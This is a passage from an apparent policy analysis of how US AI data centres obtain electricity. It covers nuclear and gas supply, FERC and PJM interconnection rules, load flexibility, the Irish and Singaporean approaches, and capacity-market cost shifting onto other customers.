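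Chiam and colleagues work for SemiAnalysis, which emphasised shortages of chips in March 2026 and of grid power in June. These positions are compatible because the June analysis expects data centres to generate their own power instead of relying on the grid. Morgan Stanley's forecast is harder to reconcile with a chip shortage, because it implies that there should be chips without power, whereas Chiam and colleagues' view implies powered buildings without chips.

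Either kind of surplus would be hard to see from outside, because companies try to match their chip orders to their buildings. Amazon typically buys servers only a few months before a data centre opens, Bryant notes, so a delay in getting power might lead to smaller chip orders rather than unused chips in warehouses. The recent rise in rental prices doesn't show which is scarce, since a shortage of either chips or powered sites would raise them.

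A shortage of powered sites probably limits new compute in the United States until about 2028, but so do shortages of processors and memory, so the first premise is only partly true. The power shortage is usually of working connections or the equipment for them, rather than of the energy that a power purchase agreement (PPA) covers.

### Why a contract does not connect a building

Most of the big nuclear contracts deliver power through the grid, so a local utility still has to connect each data centre. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe a typical problem, in which a utility agrees to supply 500 MW in 2027 but later postpones this to 2029 because it cannot get transformers or high-voltage breakers in time. A contract with a reactor elsewhere on the grid does not speed up delivery of this equipment.

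Co-location ties power more closely to a particular data centre. Amazon plans to draw 1,200 MW beside Vistra's Comanche Peak nuclear plant in Texas under a 20-year contract, which would support about 945,000 H100e at the same conversion rate. But Amazon will not get the full amount until 2032. State regulators must also review the arrangement because the plant already supplies the grid, and they can require the data centre to cut its demand in an emergency.

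### Gas, renewables and nuclear power

A developer that cannot get a grid connection in time can generate electricity on site, usually from gas. Companies have proposed or begun developing 47 GW of such projects for American data centres, according to Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA. Many may never open, and satellite images show that only about a fifth have begun land clearing or construction. The IEA expects on-site gas to power around 15–27 GW of data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. The uprates and restarts under contract to technology companies would add only about 3 GW, some of it after 2030.

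Analysts disagree about whether on-site gas can power a data centre sooner than the grid can. The IEA doubts it because turbines are scarce and a site without grid backup needs much extra generating capacity. But Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that developers have avoided the turbine shortage by using fuel cells and piston engines from other manufacturers, and they expect on-site power to supply more than half of new American data centres from 2028.

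Reliability is also becoming less of an obstacle. Cloud companies traditionally aimed to have power 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of outages a year. Many of Meta's new AI data centres are designed for only 99%, which allows up to 88 hours, and have no backup generators. Building a gas plant to that standard is much cheaper. The lower standard also makes a reactor's steady output less valuable, because a company that can tolerate more interruptions has more alternatives to nuclear power.

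Meta is one of the largest buyers of nuclear power, but it is using gas for its biggest new sites. In Ohio, it is buying power from two of Vistra's reactors, but its campus there will never connect to PJM's grid, so the nuclear contracts and the data centre serve different purposes.

The IEA expects renewables and natural gas to lead in meeting new data-centre demand worldwide because they are available and cost-competitive. Renewables and batteries together should supply about half of the additional electricity, according to e-mc2.gr's *Power-hungry AI data centres seen driving demand for fossil fuels*. Small reactors would start to contribute more by 2035. Technology companies are very interested in them. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026) reports that conditional agreements for small reactors have grown from 25 GW to 45 GW, though developers may never build many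 of these reactors.

Technology companies' American nuclear contracts, which cover existing plants, uprates and restarts, total about 12.2 GW. At 93% of full output, that would be 99 TWh a year. In April 2026 the IEA projected that data centres' worldwide demand would grow by 465 TWh between 2025 and 2030. The contracts would equal about 21% of that growth, or 19% on the agency's higher November projection. Only the uprates and restarts would add new generation, about 25 TWh, or 5% of the growth. The third premise is right that nuclear power is limited, but its claim that nothing else can replace it is wrong.

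### Growing without a nuclear contract

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is clear evidence that nuclear contracts do not decide who gets computing capacity. It has no known nuclear contract, yet by the end of 2025 it had the equivalent of about 550,000 Nvidia H100 chips at its two Colossus data centres in Memphis. According to Epoch AI, it rented gas generation before it had a grid connection, installed turbines before it had permits, and imported a gas plant from overseas.

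SpaceXAI also planned to expand Colossus 2 to around 1.4 million H100 equivalents in 2026, according to Epoch AI. With chips as efficient as the GB200, the computing equipment alone would need about 1.2 GW, more than a large nuclear reactor produces. Few companies would accept the same legal risks, and opposition to gas turbines could make the method harder to repeat. But SpaceXAI got so much capacity running so quickly that it could rent some to Anthropic, a competitor that had no power plant of its own.

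OpenAI and Anthropic have no known nuclear contracts either. They rent compute from companies that have already arranged the power. Anthropic gained about 300,000 H100 equivalents from Colossus 1 in a single deal, roughly what a 380 MW power contract would support. OpenAI forecasts at least 10 GW of capacity in 2027, which would be close to the total nuclear capacity that technology companies have under contract.

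Companies that rent computing capacity risk getting it late. SoftBank-backed SB Energy has contracts to build 8.8 GW of data centres, with much of the capacity meant for OpenAI, but none of them was operating in October 2026. A contract can limit a tenant's financial loss. If the start-up Nscale is late in delivering capacity under its $44.6 billion contract with Anthropic, Anthropic may be able to cancel without liability, but it would still be without the chips.

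Neoclouds can also find power elsewhere. Crusoe, which builds AI data centres and rents out chips, has agreements for 525.5 MW from existing generation at its Goodnight campus in Texas. It has also applied for an air permit for up to 933 MW of gas generation there. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the campus to have about 1 GW of computing equipment.

The hyperscalers' share of the world's compute rose in 2024 and 2025, while the share held by neoclouds and others fell. Nuclear contracts can't explain much of that increase because most of their deliveries had not begun. The hyperscalers' far larger budgets for chips and buildings are a more likely cause.

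### Foreclosure through power contracts

A hyperscaler could in principle contract for nuclear power it does not need in order to keep it from competitors. It could afford this, since paying $30 per megawatt-hour above the market price for a 1,000 MW reactor's output would cost about $244 million a year, less than 3% of the yearly cost of a 1 GW data centre.

This strategy is flawed because the reactor would keep feeding the grid. Any competitor with a connection could still buy electricity from the market, although it would miss out on the fixed price and the clean-energy certificates. The hyperscaler would harm competitors more if its new data centres pushed up the market price. But even a 20% increase would raise a competitor's total costs by only about 1.4%, and it would also raise costs at any of the hyperscaler's sites without a fixed price.

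Foreclosure is more plausible when a company uses up something specific, such as the spare capacity at a substation, a site beside a power plant or a manufacturer's next available turbines. A competitor can't buy these on a wholesale market. It may find another site or supplier, but perhaps a year or two later.

The financial terms of a grid connection can exclude smaller companies even if nobody intends to shut out competitors. Utilities increasingly ask data-centre developers for large deposits, bank guarantees or a promise to pay for power whether or not they use it. Switch, a data-centre company, arranged a multibillion-dollar credit facility in 2026 to back such obligations. A start-up could have a good site and enough customers but fail to raise the guarantee. The fourth premise is therefore weak for nuclear contracts but stronger for grid connections and the equipment and guarantees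 they require.

### What the contracts give their buyers

The clearest benefit of contracted power is a predictable price. In Epoch AI's cost model, doubling the electricity price would add $590 million a year per gigawatt of computing equipment, or 7% of total costs. A fixed-price contract can protect the buyer from that increase, which could take a large part of a neocloud's profit. This protection might matter in a price war, but it is unlikely to keep anyone out of the market.

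Contracts that include certificates also let companies claim that they use clean power. The certificates help a hyperscaler meet its climate targets even while it builds gas plants for new data centres. An AI start-up without such targets has much less reason to pay for the certificates.

A nuclear contract may also improve a company's political position. Bryant lists local opposition, construction bans and slow permits among the causes of data-centre delays. A company that has paid for an uprate or a restart can tell officials that it is bringing new supply. That argument is harder to make if the company has bought the output of a plant already running. It is difficult to measure how much this helps.

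The contracts have so far done little to help their buyers add computing capacity sooner. On-site gas, rented capacity and newer chips in existing buildings can add compute before most of the planned uprates are finished. Co-location at a running plant can be faster, but regulators must approve it. Nuclear contracts would matter much more if grid operators gave earlier connections to customers that bring new supply, because a company that paid for an uprate could then move up the queue.

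## Rules for allocating scarce grid capacity

Paying for new generation gets a company connected sooner only where the rules reward it. American utilities have traditionally handled connection applications in the order they arrive, so a customer that provides a new power plant gets no priority. Regulators and grid operators spent much of 2026 debating whether to change this.

These rules allocate the right to draw a certain amount of power at a certain place and time. The place matters because a utility with 1,000 MW to spare in Ohio can't supply it to a data centre in Virginia if the lines between them are full. The time matters because most grids have plenty of spare capacity on a mild night in April and very little on a hot afternoon in July. Under *firm service*, the operator plans to supply the customer at all hours. Under *non-firm service*, the operator may interrupt supply when capacity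 is short.

A grid can run short of wires or power plants, and more of one does not make up for a lack of the other.

### Four applicants for 1,000 MW

Suppose an area has 1,000 MW to spare at its busiest hour, and four applicants want a total of 1,470 MW. Each will accept less than it asked for.

| Applicant | Request (MW) | Applied | Ready to use power | Bid per MW per year | New supply it can bring |
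|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler | 1,000 | First | In two years | $400,000 | 500 MW |
| Factory | 150 | Second | Next year | $60,000 | None |
| University computing centre | 20 | Third | Waiting for a grant | $20,000 | None |
| Neocloud | 300 | Fourth | Next year | $450,000 | None |

Six possible rules give these results, in megawatts:

| Rule | Hyperscaler | Neocloud | Factory | University | What it rewards |
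|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Applying early |
| First ready | 550 | 300 | 150 | 0 | Having land, permits, equipment and money |
| Highest bidder | 700 | 300 | 0 | 0 | Being able and willing to pay |
| Bring your own generation | 1,000 | 300 | 150 | 20 | Financing new supply |
| Interruptible service | 1,000 | 300 | 150 | 20 | Being able to use less at busy times |
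| Selection by public authority | 500 | 300 | 150 | 20 | Meeting the authority's criteria |

*First come, first served* is simple and hard to manipulate to favour a friend. But it gives the hyperscaler everything, although two other applicants could use the power a year sooner. If the neocloud had applied a day before the hyperscaler, it would have got its 300 MW. When applications are cheap, developers also have reason to file several for the same data centre in different places and drop the ones they don't need, so the queue overstates real demand.

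A *first ready* rule, which gives capacity to the projects that are ready soonest, removes many speculative applications. It also favours companies that can afford to buy land and order transformers before they know whether they will get a connection. A university still waiting for its grant would lose out to them.

An auction would allocate the power to whoever will pay the most for it. The two data-centre bids are realistic, since on Epoch AI's cost estimates one month of delay costs an AI data centre about $660,000 per megawatt. A factory can't match those bids. The neocloud wins its full share because it bids more per megawatt, but the result would change if the hyperscaler refused to take less than 1,000 MW. The hyperscaler's bid would then be worth $400 million a year, against $144 million for the other three together, and an auctioneer seeking the most revenue would give it all the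 power.

*Bring your own generation* puts the hyperscaler first because only it offers new supply. The hyperscaler takes 500 MW of the existing capacity and meets the rest of its demand from its own plant, which leaves 500 MW for the other three, who need only 470 MW. This works only if the plant is in the right area and opens on time. If the plant is five years late and the hyperscaler connects anyway, it takes all 1,000 MW and the others have to wait.

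Under *interruptible service*, all four applicants can connect if someone will give up 470 MW at the busiest hours. The two data centres could do this by cutting their combined demand by 36%. Even 100 hours of these cuts a year would reduce the four applicants' total energy use by less than 0.4%.

The result of *selection by public authority* depends on what the authority wants. Here it reserves capacity for research and manufacturing and allows no company more than half of the total. An authority that cared most about tax revenue might give the hyperscaler all of it. Officials may also misjudge the applicants or favour whichever one lobbies best.

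The hyperscaler gets at least half the capacity under every rule. The university gets its 20 MW only when another applicant adds supply or accepts interruptions, or when an authority sets some capacity aside. Real systems usually combine several rules, and in the United States the federal and state governments each control some of them.

### Which government decides

The Federal Power Act divides authority over electricity between FERC and the states. FERC has said that states keep "exclusive authority" over the terms of retail sales, retail rate design and power plant siting, according to Mondaq's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. States also decide the generation mix and regulate transmission within their borders.

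FERC writes the rules for the interstate transmission service that a utility or other supplier buys for a large data centre. The law firm Blank Rome (2025) notes that FERC also oversees how power plants connect to lines under its jurisdiction. FERC's authority over the data centre's own connection is disputed, and in December 2025 FERC declined to settle the question for data centres at power plants.

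### The December 2025 order on co-location

The dispute over Amazon's direct connection to Susquehanna had shown that PJM's rules barely addressed data centres beside power plants. On 18 December 2025, FERC found those rules unjust and unreasonable and told PJM to offer a choice of four services (*Order on Show Cause Proceeding, Directing Compliance Filings, Establishing Paper Hearing*, 2025).

Take a 500 MW data centre beside a reactor. The services differ mainly in what happens when the reactor stops.

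- **Network integration transmission service** is ordinary firm service. The grid must be able to supply all 500 MW without the reactor.
- **Interim non-firm service** is for a customer that wants ordinary firm service but is waiting for new lines or transformers. It can draw power in the meantime, subject to interruption.
- **Firm contract demand** guarantees a fixed amount, perhaps 100 MW. If the reactor stops, the data centre must run on that 100 MW or find the other 400 MW on its own site.
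- **Non-firm contract demand** guarantees nothing. The data centre may use the grid when there is room.

The interim service is probably the most useful to a developer that wants power quickly. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* explains that a large data centre on ordinary service would probably have had to wait for every necessary upgrade. With the interim service, the data centre can now start earlier if it accepts interruptions until the upgrades are complete.

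The order also reduces the work needed to connect a new plant. If a 1,000 MW generator will supply 900 MW to a co-located load and send only 100 MW to the grid, PJM only has to study the 100 MW, according to Mondaq's *FERC Directs Revisions to Enable Co-Located Load*.

Existing plants face a stricter condition because diverting a running reactor's output to a data centre takes it away from other customers. According to Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*, the owner must pay for the upgrades needed to keep the grid reliable and cannot divert the output until they are in service. Google's uprates and Amazon's original plan for Susquehanna would therefore face different obstacles if the companies proposed them as co-location today.

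PJM went through two more rounds at FERC to turn the order into detailed rules. In April 2026 FERC accepted PJM's new procedures for requesting co-location but rejected its definition of "co-located load", according to Willkie's *FERC Greenlights PJM Co-Located Load Framework in Part* (2026). In June FERC set many of the rates and terms for the three new services and ordered PJM to make further changes, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026).

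### The June 2026 orders to six grid operators

The December order did not help most data centres, because they are not beside a power plant. In October 2025 the US energy secretary had asked FERC to standardise how all large loads connect to the transmission system. The request seemed urgent given PJM's forecast that peak demand would grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centres responsible for 30 GW. The utility AES Ohio forecast that new demand would nearly triple its peak by 2032.

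On 18 June 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators it regulates to either justify their existing rules or explain how they would fix them, rather than writing a national rule itself. The order stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted (Sorg and Paullin, 2026, *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*). But Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to act, adding, "I say this not as a threat, but as a statement of duty" (quoted in Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

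The order addressed to PJM, FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), covers four subjects:

1. how a utility applies for transmission service for a large load, and how PJM studies the request
2. how PJM discloses and recovers the cost of upgrades
3. what services PJM offers to large loads that can limit their use of the grid
4. what terms apply to a power plant that serves a large load beside it or close by

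FERC proposed to define a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site, with a peak demand of at least 50 MW and a connection above 69 kilovolts. The definition excludes co-located loads because FERC is dealing with them separately. The hyperscaler, neocloud and factory in the invented case would count if they connected above 69 kilovolts, but the university would not.

The third subject could change who gets connected first. If every operator had to offer non-firm service, a company willing to accept interruptions would no longer need to be next to a reactor to qualify for it. FERC cited as an example the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the central United States and already has a conditional service for large loads.

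FERC also told the operators to avoid disrupting existing agreements and to allow reasonable time for those close to completion. This is fair to companies that spent money relying on the old rules. It also protects early applicants, and the hyperscalers have probably signed more of these agreements than anyone else.

### PJM's plan and its rejection

Better application procedures don't help when a region has too few power plants. In a November 2025 complaint, PJM's independent market monitor proposed connecting large data centres only "when they can be served reliably" (quoted in OPSI's *Motion for Acceptance of Late-Filed Answer and Answer* (2025)). New data centres would have waited in a queue until there was enough generation. FERC denied the complaint in March 2026 and said it was considering the issues in other cases, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies IMM Complaint*.

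PJM preferred to connect the data centres and interrupt their power when necessary. Its plan, filed on 13 August 2026, combined a "bring your own new capacity" rule with a form of non-firm service. The rule would require utilities and other suppliers to bring new generating capacity at least equal to the peak demand of their new large loads. PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026) explains what would happen to any uncovered load.

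When supplies ran low, PJM would tell each utility how many megawatts to cut. Areas with more uncovered load would have to cut more, according to the American Public Power Association. States and utilities would choose which customers had to reduce their use. A data centre with backup generators could keep running on those.

In the invented case, the hyperscaler has 500 MW of demand without matching supply, the neocloud 300 MW and the factory 150 MW, a total of 950 MW. If PJM asked the area to cut 190 MW and the utility divided the cut in proportion to uncovered demand, each would lose 20% of that demand, or 100 MW for the hyperscaler, 60 MW for the neocloud and 30 MW for the factory. The university would be too small to take part. The hyperscaler would lose only a tenth of its total demand because it had paid for new supply, while the neocloud would lose a fifth.

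POWER Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* reports that, in an emergency, PJM would have called on the new large loads to cut demand before the customers it already pays to do so when power is short. From the 2029/30 capacity auction onwards, PJM would also have stopped buying capacity for uncovered loads.

FERC rejected most of PJM's plan on 9 October 2026, including the capacity rule and the interim service. Its main reasons were that the plan intruded on the states' jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

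FERC wrote that federal law "leaves to the states alone 'any other sale'", above all retail sales (SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026)). PJM had tried to avoid a conflict with state authority by setting only the number of megawatts and leaving the choice of customers to others, and its filing called the plan "a product of cooperative federalism" (PJM, 2026). But the plan still determined which class of retail customer would lose power first, and PJM can't easily remove that feature without giving up the plan.

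The concern about discrimination may be easier to answer. The rule would have treated two identical data centres on the same street differently if one connected before the rule and the other after it. PJM could reply that it had already planned for the older one's demand, and that the newer one could avoid the cuts by bringing supply. FERC might accept such a distinction if PJM justified it better.

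*FERC Denies Plan That Would Shield Energy Customers* (Douglas, 2026) presents FERC's rejection of PJM's plan as a loss for ordinary customers, who compete with data centres for electricity. These customers would have been less likely to lose power under the plan. States can still protect them, as Texas did in 2025 with a law that requires new loads of 75 MW or more to be able to disconnect in a grid emergency. But a shortage in one PJM state affects the others, so a state that adopts strict rules may lose a data centre to its neighbour and still share the resulting shortage.

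FERC kept two small parts of the plan, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026). Ten days earlier, it had frozen PJM's plan to hold an emergency auction for new power supply. PJM has since revised that plan, and the amount it needs to buy may have fallen from 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW because utilities lowered their forecasts of large loads. Howland (2026), in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*, attributes these figures to analysts at Jefferies. A fall of about 90% suggests that many of the expected data centres were speculative or further off than utilities had thought. Any rule that rations capacity using such forecasts could turn away real customers while reserving power for data centres that may never be built.

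### What is in force and what is pending

The grid operators filed their main answers to the June orders on 16 November 2026. Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that PJM proposed to study new large loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review. The other operators focused on flexible loads, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and clearer costs. Patel (2026) calls the reforms sweeping in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*.

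A joint study could encourage data centres to bring their own generation without requiring it. A power plant close to a data centre can supply it without using much of the wider network, so the pair may need fewer upgrades than they would separately. FERC's June order treats a plant and a load as close if, for example, they are no more than two substations apart. Most hyperscalers' nuclear contracts are with plants much further from their data centres, so they would gain little from a joint study.

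FERC has approved one fast track, for power plants rather than data centres. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for ‘shovel-ready’ power projects* that PJM will consider up to 10 applications a year for two years. It will apply a first-ready rule, under which each project must be at least 250 MW and able to run within three years. Twenty projects of the minimum size would add 5,000 MW, although some may fail.

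| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Services for co-located loads in PJM | FERC has ordered them and set most terms; it told PJM in June to revise further details |
| PJM's fast track for power plants | Approved in June |
| Market monitor's queue for large loads | Rejected in March |
| PJM's capacity rule and interim service | Rejected in October |
| PJM's emergency purchase of supply | Frozen by FERC, then revised by PJM |
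| Grid operators' November proposals | Awaiting FERC's decisions |

PJM has no region-wide rule for which new data centres must wait, or lose power first, when generation runs short. If it exhausted its other emergency measures, it would have to order utilities to disconnect customers, possibly including homes.

### How much load flexibility could add

The case for interruptible service rests largely on a study from Duke University. Norris, Profeta, Patino-Echeverri and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Load Growth*, examined 22 of the largest American power systems, which together serve about 95% of the country's peak demand. They asked how much constant new demand each system could have served without exceeding its past seasonal peak, if the new customers cut their use whenever the total would have gone over it. The share of its yearly energy that a new load gives up is:

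*curtailment rate = Σ max(0, existing demand + new load − peak) ÷ (8,760 × new load)*

The sum runs over every hour of the year. The researchers increased the new load until the curtailment rate reached a chosen limit.

| Limit on curtailment | New load that could connect | Hours per year with some curtailment | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
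| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

A rate of 0.25% is equivalent to shutting down completely for about 22 hours a year. The cuts are spread over 85 hours, so the average cut is about a quarter of the new load.

This would be a very good bargain for most AI companies. By Epoch AI's cost estimates, leaving a data centre with 1 GW of computing equipment idle for 0.25% of the time wastes about $21 million a year, and opening it one month sooner saves enough to cover 30 years of such interruptions. The 99% standard at Meta's newer AI data centres already allows about as many hours without power as the study's lowest limit requires.

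In 2025 the software company Emerald AI tested whether a data centre could cut its power use on request, using a cluster of 256 chips at an Oracle site in Phoenix, Arizona (Colangelo et al., 2025, *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*). Its software slowed or paused jobs that could wait, which reduced the cluster's power use by 25% for three hours while more urgent jobs still met their performance targets. The cut was as deep as the average curtailment in the Duke study, and it lasted longer. But the cluster drew well under a megawatt, and a utility would want to see the same result at a thousand times that scale before relying on it. Google has also agreed with two utilities, Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, to reduce its machine-learning work when demand on the grid is high.

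Training is easier to interrupt than inference, because a developer can save a partly trained model and resume later. During an interruption, a company running inference would have to send customers' requests to another region or run its backup generators, which local air-quality rules may restrict. Hyperscalers have data centres in many regions, so they can move work between them more easily than a neocloud with two or three sites.

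The 76 GW figure is best read as an upper estimate because the Duke researchers did not model the limits of transmission lines. A system could have spare capacity overall while the substation near the data centre is full.

The method also assumes that a system able to meet its past peak could meet the same demand at any time in that season. Plant owners schedule repairs for months when demand is lower, and a grid with many data centres would have fewer such months. The recent shortfall in PJM's capacity auction is another reason for doubt, because PJM may not have enough plants to meet its existing peak plus a normal reserve.

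Some power cuts could also last much longer than the average. A cold spell can keep demand high for several days, and a data centre with two hours of battery power might have to shut down. A grid operator will count on flexible load only if it can enforce cuts on such days, when the data centre's customers may be least willing to accept them. Flexibility could still add tens of gigawatts even if only half the estimate proved usable, and it is available sooner than most new plants.

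### Ireland and Singapore

Some governments choose among data centres much more directly. Ireland began to do so because data centres' share of its electricity use was growing fast, from 5% in 2015 to 14% in 2021. In November 2021 its energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, told the grid companies to judge applications by whether the site was in a congested area, whether the data centre would bring its own generation or storage, and whether it could reduce its demand on request.

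The grid operator, EirGrid, then effectively stopped offering new connections around Dublin until 2028. Data centres' share of Ireland's electricity use still rose to 22% by 2024, because companies with existing connection agreements continued to expand. The restriction therefore favoured existing operators, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, over new entrants to the Dublin market. Some developers without a grid connection sought gas connections instead, which relieved pressure on the electricity grid but did not help Ireland meet its climate targets.

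In December 2025 the regulator replaced these criteria with firmer requirements. A new data centre must provide generation or storage to match its full demand, on site or nearby, and make it available to the electricity market. Within six years, it must also match 80% of its yearly use with new renewable generation in Ireland. Under a rule like this, the hyperscaler in the invented case could connect only the 500 MW it can cover, and the neocloud could connect nothing. A rule meant to protect the grid can therefore exclude companies that can't finance a power plant. This rule is stricter than the PJM plan that FERC rejected, which would have let data centres without matching supply connect if they accepted interruptions.

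Singapore has little land for solar or wind power, and its data centres used about 7% of its electricity in 2020. It stopped approving new data centres in 2019, then held a competition for new capacity in 2022. Applicants had to meet a strict efficiency standard, a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.3 or lower, and show how they would strengthen Singapore's economy and its role as a hub for international data traffic. The government received more than 20 proposals and in July 2023 chose four, with a combined capacity of about 80 MW. The winners were Microsoft, the data-centre companies Equinix and GDS, and a consortium of AirTrunk and ByteDance.

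The process let Singapore choose efficient projects and spread a small amount of capacity among several companies. But the awards came about four years after the pause, and 80 MW would power only about 57,000 H100 chips. A second competition opened in December 2025 for at least 200 MW and requires green energy to supply at least half of each project's power. Much of the demand that Singapore turned away went across the strait to Johor, Malaysia, where developers have built far more capacity than Singapore has awarded.

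## Who pays for the power supply of data centres

A data centre that gets a grid connection brings costs with it, and some of them can end up on other people's bills. *Cost shifting* happens when one group of customers pays for costs that another group caused. With data centres it can happen in three ways:

- **Wires.** A utility builds a line or substation for one data centre and recovers the cost from all its customers.
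- **Capacity.** Extra demand raises the price that every buyer pays to keep power plants available.
- **Energy.** Extra demand makes the grid run more expensive plants, which raises the hourly price of electricity for everyone.

The costs passed on to other customers are easiest to see in charges for power lines. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, estimated that ordinary customers in PJM would pay about $4.4 billion for data-centre connections from 2024 alone, Utility Dive reported in October 2025.

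Data centres' effect on energy prices is much harder to measure. PJM's average energy price rose by half in 2025, from about $34 to $51 per megawatt-hour, while average demand rose by less than 4%. Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) attributes 58.5% of the price increase to fuel and other consumables. Data centres may have contributed to this portion too, because higher demand brings in less efficient plants that burn more fuel, but nobody has separated their effect from that of expensive gas.

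### Deciding who caused a cost

American regulators generally try to follow a principle called *cost causation*, under which the customers who cause a cost should pay it. This works well for a line that serves only one data centre. But most equipment has several users, and its cost can then be divided in more than one way consistent with the principle.

Suppose a utility builds a $100 million substation for a 400 MW data centre and 100 MW of ordinary growth. Without the data centre, it would have built a $60 million substation five years later. The utility could charge the data centre the whole $100 million, because the project would not have gone ahead this year without it. It could charge $80 million, in proportion to use. Or it could charge only the extra cost, which is $57 million, because spending $60 million in five years is equivalent to spending $43 million today at 7% interest. A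 lawyer could defend any of the three figures under the principle of cost causation.

A capacity shortage is hard to attribute to one group of customers, because a megawatt of air conditioning strains the grid as much as a megawatt of AI chips on the hottest afternoon of the year. Blaming data centres for the shortage assumes that older customers have first claim on existing plants. Many people would find that fair, but it is a value judgment that measuring electricity use can't settle.

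### One price for every buyer

PJM's capacity auction accepts the cheapest offers first, and the most expensive offer it accepts sets the price for all of them. In a hypothetical auction, plant owners offer 900 MW at $50 per megawatt per day, 100 MW at $100 and 30 MW at $300. Ordinary customers need 1,000 MW, and a new data centre adds another 30 MW of demand.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity bought | 1,000 MW | 1,030 MW |
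| Price per MW per day | $100 | $300 |
| Ordinary customers pay per day | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Data centre pays per day | – | $9,000 |

A 3% increase in demand triples the price from $100 to $300. The data centre pays the same rate as everyone else but covers only $9,000 of the $209,000 increase in the total power bill. Most of that increase goes to owners who were willing to run their plants for $50 or $100. If the data centre had brought 30 MW of its own supply, the price would have stayed at $100.

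Paying each plant only what it bid might save less than it seems to, as Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, a study for New Jersey's utility regulator. When all plants receive the same price, an owner can safely offer at cost. If each plant received its own bid, owners would try to guess the highest successful offer and bid just below it.

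A high price is also meant to attract new plants, but so far it has attracted few. In its latest auction, held in July 2026, PJM bought 138,318 MW of capacity for the year from June 2028. New plants, and upgrades that raised the capacity of existing ones, provided 525 MW of that, or 0.4%, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The total was 6,831 MW short of the reliability requirement, compared with a shortfall of 6,516 MW in the previous auction.

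The table shows the price for most of the region, with the market monitor's estimate of how much data centres added.

| Delivery year | Price per MW per day | Auction total | Added by data centres | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | – | – |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 63% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% |
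| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% |

Prices in the last three auctions would have been higher without a cap, which PJM introduced after an agreement with Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro. New Project Media's *PJM auction hits price cap, clears 6.8 GW short of reliability requirement* reports that the July auction would otherwise have cleared at $554.72, and at $776.69 around Chicago. The monitor estimates that the cap saved buyers $13.1 billion in the previous two auctions, according to Utility Dive. PJM warns that a cap can also discourage investment, which would prolong the shortage.

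At the prices in the table, 10 MW of capacity costs a business about $8,800 a month in 2024/25 and, even with the cap, about $99,000 a month in 2028/29. But the auction totals overstate what customers pay in total, since some suppliers own plants or hold contracts at other prices.

### The market monitor's estimate

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's market monitor, calculates the effect of data centres by comparing each auction's actual result with what the auction would have cost if existing and forecast data-centre demand were removed from the demand forecast. For 2026/27, Lahvis and colleagues report that data centres raised the total cost by 82.1% but the amount of capacity bought by only 0.7%.

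Joseph Bowring, the monitor's president, told Utility Dive that the difference over the last four auctions comes to $29.4 billion, or 46% of the $63.6 billion total. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Utility Load Forecasts of Unbuilt Data Centers Costing Customers $47 Billion* (2026) has a larger figure in its headline, but that figure matches the total value of the first three of these auctions. The monitor attributed about $23 billion of that total to data centres.

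The share in the table falls because the price cap limits how much data centres can raise the total, not because they are becoming less important. Without the cap, they would have raised the 2027/28 total by 283% instead of 65.5%.

From January to July 2026, data centres added $10.48 per megawatt-hour to the wholesale cost of power through the capacity market, about 9% of the total, according to Utility Dive (2026). A household that uses 12 MWh a year would pay about $126 a year for this if its supplier passed on the average in full. Any effect of data centres on energy or transmission prices would be additional.

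Data centres pay part of the increase in capacity costs, because they buy capacity at the same high price as everyone else. Other customers pay most of it, because they use far more of the region's power. Bowring therefore slightly overstated the point when he told Industrial Info Resources that the data centres are not paying this cost themselves and that it falls on all customers.

### Disputes over the estimate

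Much of the demand in the calculation doesn't exist yet. The Ohio manufacturers' summary of the monitor's analysis of the 2027/28 auction attributes a 61% price increase to forecasts of unbuilt data centres and only a 4% increase to existing and committed ones. If many of the unbuilt projects never open, customers will have paid for capacity nobody needed. RTO Insider published an argument that this may already have cost consumers billions.

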